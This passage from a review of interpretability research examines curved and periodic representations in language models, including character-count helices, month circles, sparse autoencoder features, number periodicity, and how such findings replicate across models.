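| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 71.9% | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Training towards the shape | 73.3% | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Original with the improved coordinates patched in | 37.3% | 12.9 | Not given |

On the months task, training towards the shape worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. On line breaking, it removed nearly half the error, and with five or more earlier lines as examples it came within about 0.4 characters of ordinary fine-tuning. These results support the earlier descriptions of these representations, because a wrong description would be unlikely to make such a useful training target.

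The patching result casts doubt on whether the cleaner shape caused the improvement. Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, token by token, which reduced the error by only 0.6 of a possible 6.2 characters. Patching in the improved circles for the months of the year gained one percentage point out of 37. The fit to the helix also doesn't track performance, since ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the fit but gave the lowest error.

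One explanation is that the adapter has to estimate each count more accurately to put it in the right place on the helix. The better estimates could then reach other directions of the activation, and later layers might use those directions instead of the helix. The months experiment supports this. Patching the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain, so the improvement occupies few dimensions but lies largely outside the supervised circles.

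Todd and colleagues had found those circles and the helix with probes, and later layers may not use the directions that a probe reads. This could also be why Feucht and colleagues had to amplify their probe-based steering tenfold. However, deleting the three principal components that contain the helix sharply increased the line-breaking error, while deleting three random dimensions did not. The model needs something in those components, but the experiments don't show that it needs a helix. Training towards a straight line of counts would be a useful comparison, because a line carries the same information in a different shape.

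### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

A sparse autoencoder describes activations with separate features, so it might seem to give a rival account of a curve. In line breaking, ten features specified the character count almost as well as the position on the curve did. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, worked out what it would mean for an autoencoder to represent a whole shape. By their definition, it *captures* the shape if one small, fixed group of features $S$ reconstructs every point $x$ on it:

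$$\left\|x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\right\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $D_i$ is its direction, and the group has no more features than the shape has dimensions. For a circle of months that lies away from the origin, three features could be enough, all active for every month in proportions that vary by month. *Shattering* is the other extreme, in which each month has its own feature. *Dilution* lies between the two, with many features covering overlapping stretches of the year.

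On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, helices and tori, allowing too few features to be active at once led to shattering, and allowing too many led to dilution. Intermediate numbers led to capture. The researchers then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Reconstructing a shape took many more features than it had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

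Labels for individual features can hide what the features have in common. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model that runs from perfect rhymes for "-ore", such as "door", through "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". None of the automatic labels for the curve's features mentioned rhyme, and they included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and a description of right triangles.

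Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This method correctly grouped the features for weekdays, colours and temperatures, whereas comparing their directions did not. The test was small, with three features per concept, but it suggests that Engels and colleagues could have missed some shapes in Mistral 7B, where they grouped features by direction and found only weekdays and months.

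A diluted curve doesn't show whether the model computes with the curve or treats its values separately. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* emphasises that an autoencoder can preserve a curve even while dividing it among separate features, and the division depends partly on the training penalty. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability should take geometric objects as its basic units, but their evidence mostly concerns how autoencoders represent the curves. Only a brief steering demonstration tests whether the model uses them.

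### Neurons as the basic unit

Some researchers pose a more direct challenge: they want to study a model's own neurons without first learning features or fitting curves. The usual objection is that many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that this is much less of a problem than researchers had assumed. Among other things, they set out to test whether the meaningful units might instead be clusters of neurons, or directions and manifolds. Three of the five authors also worked on the paper by Bhalla and colleagues earlier in the year.

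A study of the perceptron neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each run increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from the few occasions when it is strongly active. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Automated agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, and passages on similar topics would be harder to tell apart.

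Cammarata makes a broader case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He counts each neuron's positive and negative extremes separately and estimates that about 90% of these extremes in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He says the figure depends on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one thing.

The addition neurons in Llama show how descriptions in terms of neurons and of manifolds can both be right. Tigges and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues' work as research on neurons, while Goodfire presented it as describing a mechanism that operates over manifolds. In the formula for $z_T$, each term is one neuron's contribution, and the sum is a point on a circle. The two descriptions also depend on each other. One of the 28 neurons has period 10, which explains why it responds to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and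 seventeen hours after 16:00. The neurons, in turn, explain how the model multiplies its inputs, which the circle alone doesn't.

The two descriptions are less interchangeable in other cases. Attention heads compare queries and keys without perceptron neurons, so the evidence from those neurons doesn't extend to the rotation used to compare character counts with line widths. For weekdays, the two descriptions differ on whether positions between the days carry meaning, and the time-of-day experiments favour separate states.

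## How far a finding in one model holds in others

The most detailed accounts of how a language model uses a shape each cover only one model. Gurnee and colleagues traced line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Feucht and colleagues traced calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. Other models might have the same shapes but use them differently, so anyone who claims that such a finding "replicates" has to specify what the researchers changed and what stayed the same.

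### What can change and what can carry over

Researchers can repeat an experiment with other prompts, layers, training seeds, model sizes, model families, architectures or concepts, but success with one of these is little evidence of success with the others. With supervised multi-dimensional scaling, for example, the best-fitting shape for dates was nearly always the same in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, but it changed when the question in the prompt changed. In small networks trained on modular multiplication, toroidal patterns reappeared with every new seed, although the strongest frequencies changed.

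How well a shape fits also depends on the range of values tested. The helix that Todd and colleagues used to describe character counts in Llama 3.1 8B had an $R^2$ of 0.69 over the line widths they trained on. When they extended the counts to 300, the $R^2$ fell to 0.18 in the same model at the same layer. Even in the version they had trained towards the helix, it fell from 0.93 to 0.34.

Four different things can carry over.

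| What carries over | Test |
|---|---|
| Shape | Distances between the values match, apart from an overall scale |
| Orientation | A probe fitted in one setting works in the other without refitting |
| Heads | The heads that handle one task also handle another |
| Mechanism | The same steps lead to the answer, and the same interventions change it |

There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share an orientation, because rotating a model's whole residual stream together with its weights gives an equivalent model. Head 5 in layer 12 of one model also has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers have to match heads by what they do. Mechanisms are even harder to compare. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J both have a number helix, but Llama probably adds with a modified version of GPT-J's algorithm.

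A model's predictions don't fully determine its shapes either. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that you can apply any invertible linear map to a layer's activations, undo it in the next step, and leave every prediction unchanged. As with queries and keys, the choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary. Changing it can stretch a circle of months into an ellipse, but the months still form a closed loop in calendar order, so the loop is a better candidate for replication than its roundness.

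Picozzi also compared ten transformer, state-space and recurrent models. For each model, he measured the distances between pairs of texts, then checked whether the models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for distances between next-token probabilities and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. Models can make the same predictions with different activations, so the 0.62 correlation shows that training tends to produce similar arrangements of activations.

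### Line-breaking geometry in other tasks

According to the summary of the line-breaking study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, curves with similar geometry occur for a variety of ordered quantities. T-Tech repeated the line-breaking task in open models. It wrapped long documents at fixed widths, measured newline predictions, trained probes at each layer and published the code. Its plots show one layer each from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Pythia 410M.

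Bassi and Tomar changed the tasks as well as the models. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B on four tasks, one of which involves two quantities. As in the line-breaking study, they averaged the activations for each value and applied PCA to the averages.

| Quantity | Values | Text | Best probe result on test data | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | Code and synthetic brackets | 53–57% correct | 1 |
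| Table column | 0–8 | Synthetic tables | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | Python code | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | Synthetic tables | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0–8 | Web text | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Magnitude here is the power of ten, so 7 has magnitude 0 and 700 has magnitude 2.

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column replicate the curve in Claude because one component holds over 90% of the variance. But Claude's curve needs six components to reach 95% of the variance, even though its intrinsic dimension is 1. Averages that need only one component lie almost on a straight line. The bracket averages may not even form a line of depths. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and the average for depth 0 was far from them, so the component mostly separates text outside brackets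 from text inside them.

Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B look more like those in Claude. Of the 20 features that varied most with bracket depth, up to 15 were active mainly over a limited range of depths. One detected depth 0, and another was most active at the maximum depth. For indentation and table rows, fewer features were selective, and they tended to be most active at the value 0.

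### Heads that distort a curve

To see what attention heads do with these arrangements, Bassi and Tomar multiplied the averages by each head's $W_Q$ and computed a *twist score*,

$$\text{twist} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(d_{\text{resid}}, d_Q),$$

where $d_{\text{resid}}$ lists the distances between all pairs of values in the residual stream and $d_Q$ lists the same distances among the queries. They also measured whether the values stay in order along the queries' first principal component. The table gives the highest twist score of any head.

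| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation level | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Despite its name, the twist score can't detect a rotation, because rotation leaves all distances unchanged. The boundary heads in Claude rotate the curve of character counts, and a head that did only this would score zero. The score also ignores keys, so it can't show whether two curves line up. These experiments therefore test how much heads distort an arrangement, but don't show whether the line-breaking mechanism exists in the three models.

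Bassi and Tomar conclude from the low scores for brackets that the embedding layer already arranges tokens by depth, so heads only have to read the result. But an embedding can't contain the depth, because an opening bracket has the same embedding at depth 1 as at depth 8. It can only reflect which tokens are common at which depths. The probe results also suggest this, since accuracy is at least 99% on training tokens but about 55% on new ones. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this overfitting and attribute it to shortcuts based on token identity.

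The Qwen heads that most distorted the averages kept the indentation levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. With only six levels, a random order would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The paper describes Qwen's distortion as four to ten times stronger than Gemma's, but its maximum scores differ by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8. It suggests rotary position encoding as a possible reason for the difference, but this is unlikely because Gemma 2 uses it too.

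An outlier could explain part of the difference. In Qwen's middle layers, the first component's share of the variance jumps to almost 100% for both indentation and table rows. One average very far from the rest would have this effect. The first token of a text often has an enormous activation, and it would usually be included in the average for the value 0.

Numeric magnitude formed no clean curve in any model. The averages showed no clear order in the PCA plots, and none of the top 20 features in either Gemma model rose or fell steadily with magnitude. The features' erratic responses are better evidence against a curve, since a feature for a limited range wouldn't rise or fall steadily either. This result doesn't contradict the number helix, because the average for magnitude 2 mixes all the numbers from 100 to 999, which largely cancels a circle of period 10. Both model families also split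 numbers into single digits, so a model that has read only the first digit doesn't yet have enough information to determine the magnitude.

No head ranked among the 20 most distorting heads for all four tasks in any model, and pairs of tasks shared between zero and eight such heads. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about two, and four such lists would have only a 2% chance of sharing any. We would therefore expect no head to be common to all four tasks if the tasks were unrelated, but eight shared heads for one pair is more than chance predicts. The four-way comparison is also rather uninformative because the bracket list includes heads that hardly distort anything. Even a shared head wouldn't establish a shared mechanism, since one of the line-width heads in Claude also links the parts of split years.

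As a final test, Bassi and Tomar replaced each activation's top three components with those of a token that had a different value. In every case except numeric magnitude, this lowered probe accuracy by 26 to 83 percentage points, while replacing components along random directions lowered it by at most one point. The information is therefore concentrated in those top three components, but the test didn't measure whether the models' own predictions changed.

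### Periodic numbers in many models

Number representations have been compared across many more models. *Convergent Evolution* took the embeddings $e(n)$ of the numbers from 0 to $N-1$, usually with $N = 1{,}000$, and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly each period $T$ is present. In terms of sines and cosines, the strength is

$$S(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\|\sum_n e(n)\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_n e(n)\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2\right).$$

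A peak at $T = 10$ means the embeddings have a component that repeats every ten numbers. The paper found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in models without standard attention such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText word vectors. A list of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, so the peaks alone are weak evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

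The paper then tests whether a linear probe can read the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. It reports accuracy as Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 at chance and 100 when every answer is right. The networks in this table were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text.

| System | $\kappa$ for $T = 2$ | $\kappa$ for $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a linear recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
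| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Number frequencies alone | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, yet a probe couldn't read the last digit from it. An example from the paper's proof shows how this can happen. Put each number on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor .$$

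With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those ending in 4 start at 20, so a few cuts separate all the last digits. With $B = 31$, the numbers ending in 3 lie at 15, 46, 77 and so on up to 3,084, mixed in with the others, and the best linear classifier gets only about 11% right. The average positions for successive last digits are still 5 apart, so the strength at period 10 is the same. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit are similarly scattered along the directions that would have to separate the digits.

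Whether a probe can read remainders also depends on the training text. Replacing every number with a random one, while keeping each number's overall frequency, left the peaks intact but reduced the probe's performance to chance. Swapping numbers between documents lowered $\kappa$ for the last digit from 85 to 29, and allowing only one number in each stretch of text that the model could attend to lowered it to 45, so the surrounding words and the other numbers both contribute. The optimizer also matters, since the same transformer reached 85 with one optimizer and 72 with another.

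### Nine-digit and three-digit addition

The contrast is sharper in networks trained from scratch on addition alone. *Convergent Evolution* trained a probe to map number embeddings onto a circle with ten evenly spaced points, one for each last digit. With chance at 10%, the probe was right on 84% of test numbers for a network trained on 9-digit addition and 11% for one trained on 3-digit addition.

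The paper attributes this to how the numbers split into tokens. A 9-digit number becomes three tokens of three digits each, so each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. If the last tokens are 640 and 725, for example, the last token of the answer is 365. In the 3-digit task, every number and every answer is a single token, and no sum has to be reduced modulo 1,000.

These two tasks also differ in length and in how many distinct problems they contain. Another experiment kept 6-digit addition fixed and changed only how numbers were split into tokens. The network learned periods 2, 5 and 10 when numbers were split into three-digit chunks, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This supports the explanation, although each token also appears much less often in training when most numbers are single tokens.

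In the 3-digit task, even the random seed mattered. Of the networks trained with the AdamW optimizer, one learned to solve new problems and another, with a different seed, never did. The number base also affected which remainders networks learned, and those trained on base-15 addition learned remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15.

In pretrained models, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 carry over remarkably well, but others don't.

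| Model | Parameters | $\kappa$ for $T = 10$ | $\kappa$ for $T = 3$ | $\kappa$ for $T = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 100 | −4 | −9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 100 | 34 | −7 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 100 | 99 | 6 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7 billion | 100 | 49 | −8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100 | 100 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100 | 99 | 84 |

The period-10 result in GPT-2 also holds in the other models, but they encode remainders for 3, which the GPT-2 results alone would not lead one to expect. The probes only test whether flat boundaries separate the remainders. Ten clusters that aren't arranged in a circle would also pass, so the table doesn't show that the last digits lie on one.

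### The claim of universal number representations

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that number representations are almost perfectly universal. They compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they computed the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of numbers, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were consistently higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, although some Phi models matched the others less well.

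They also ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings by strength and found the same top 63 in every model. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, so the perfect match is partly a result of that choice. The agreement is still far beyond chance, since two random selections of 63 from about 500 frequencies would have about eight in common.

For later layers, Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe that gives each number $r$ from 0 to 999 the score

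$$s(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j r)\,(w_j\cdot x),$$

and learns the amplitudes $a_j$, phases $\phi_j$, frequencies $f_j$ and directions $w_j$. On numbers left out of training, it was right more than 80% of the time at nearly all layers of six models. A probe trained at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked at the others too, except the first and last. Within a model, the orientation therefore carries over from layer to layer, mainly because the residual stream passes the representation along. Between models, the evidence concerns similarities and frequencies, which don't depend on orientation.

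Probes trained on recipes, medical codes, dates and word problems also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the artificial prompts did not work well on natural text. Many studies of number shapes use only templates such as "23+17=", so their probes may partly depend on the template.

Štefánik and colleagues also applied the probe to months, leaving out one month at a time. In all six models, it identified 11 of the 12 and missed whichever month came first in the list, even when they reversed the order. They suspect that the probe fails at the value zero. The probe can use any frequencies, so this result supports an orderly arrangement of months but doesn't establish that December connects to January.

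### Transformers and state-space models

A *state-space model*, such as Mamba, processes text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size memory, without using attention heads. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared two transformers (Pythia and Falcon), two state-space models (Mamba and FalconMamba) and a hybrid (Jamba2).

In the transformers, a single principal component held a large share of the variance in activations, whereas in the state-space models it was much more evenly spread. In Jamba2, each attention layer made the first component more dominant, and the Mamba layers after it gradually reversed this. PCA plots of the two architectures can therefore look quite different even if both contain the same circle of months in a few low-variance directions.

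The models were more alike in their local structure. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 tokens of web text, found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and counted how many the models shared. The overlap was high at corresponding depths. After rescaling each model's activations to equal variance in every direction, they also found that the models were more similar within a single factual relation, such as people's occupations, than over text in general. This similarity appeared after about 4% of Pythia's training, while the overall distribution took about 25% to settle.

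Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call the activations for one relation a manifold, but they didn't test for circles, helices or any other specific shape. Matching neighbourhoods would be consistent with a shared circle, for example, which would put April next to March and May in both models. The remainder probes are more direct evidence that state-space models share periodic structure with transformers, but neither result shows that they share a mechanism. Mamba has no queries or keys, so it can't use a rotation inside $W_Q^TW_K$ and would have to compare a character count with a line width in another way.

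### Why agreement can mislead

People outside Anthropic can't check the best-understood case, the line-breaking paper's account of Claude, because they don't have access to the model's activations, weights or 10-million-feature dictionary. Researchers from other institutions did comment on a draft of the paper. Outsiders can test whether other models behave similarly, but a negative result in Llama wouldn't show that the account of Claude is wrong.

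Open models train on much of the same web text, so they are less independent of each other than they look. Karkada and colleagues trace circles and curves in representations to the statistics of that text, and note that these shapes appear consistently across architectures. If they are right, finding a circle of months in yet another model mainly confirms a pattern in English text.

When a set has few values, a researcher who looks through many plots may find one in the right order by chance. Seven points placed at random have a 1 in 360 chance of lying in weekday order around their centre, in either direction. Plotting every pair of the first five components at every layer of a 32-layer model gives 320 plots. If these were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one showed a ring in the right order. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but one good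 plot of weekdays is still weak evidence unless the researcher chose the layer and components beforehand. For twelve months, the chance per plot is about 1 in 20 million, so picking the best of many plots can't plausibly explain the order.

Studies also reuse the same few concepts. For example, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested weekdays, months, letters and ages. Weekdays and months are convenient but unusual because they are short, fixed lists of very common words. *Convergent Evolution* calls it an open question whether peaks can occur without readable positions for these concepts too.

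Similarity scores between models need a baseline as well, because a finite sample can produce a positive score by accident. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, shuffled the data 200 times and used a high quantile $\gamma$ of the resulting scores as a threshold. The calibrated score is

$$\rho_{\text{cal}} = \frac{\max(0,\ \rho_{\text{obs}} - \gamma)}{\rho_{\max} - \gamma},$$

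where $\rho_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed similarity and $\rho_{\max}$ the highest possible. With such controls, they found that 23 models from six families share relations between concepts, and also the way in which a change of context moves them. Similarity to the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, tracked a model's score on a general knowledge test (correlation 0.78) better than its size (0.31). Two models with the same number of parameters are therefore not necessarily a close match.

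### What a replication has to fix in advance

Suppose researchers want to know whether an open model has boundary heads like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before looking at any plots, they would have to decide on the following:

1. **Text and values.** They need natural prose at stated line widths, including some widths outside the range they use for fitting.
2. **Layer and token.** They can choose the layer by a written rule on half of the text and report results only for the other half.
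3. **Shape.** They should name the rival shapes, the score on held-out counts and the smallest lead that will count as a win.
4. **Heads.** They need a rule for selecting heads, such as the ten whose attention to the last newline changes most as the line fills up.
5. **Mechanism.** After the query and key maps, each count $i$ should match the width $i + \epsilon$, with the same $\epsilon$ at every width. In a model with rotary position encoding, this has to hold at the distances where the head attends.
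6. **Intervention.** Changing the count by a set amount should move the predicted newline by a similar amount, while an equally large change in random directions should not.

The plan should also include the controls: shuffled counts, randomly chosen heads, an untrained copy of the model and, where several training runs are available, more than one seed. It should say which results would count as failure at each level. For example, if the curve appears but no head has a constant offset, the shape has carried over without the mechanism.

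Testing rival shapes is particularly important in a replication. When Todd and colleagues trained Llama to put character counts on an evenly spaced straight line, its line-breaking error was 8.4 characters, compared with 7.3 for the helix and 13.5 for the original model. The straight line achieved most of the helix's improvement, but researchers who tried only the helix would have credited that improvement to its shape.
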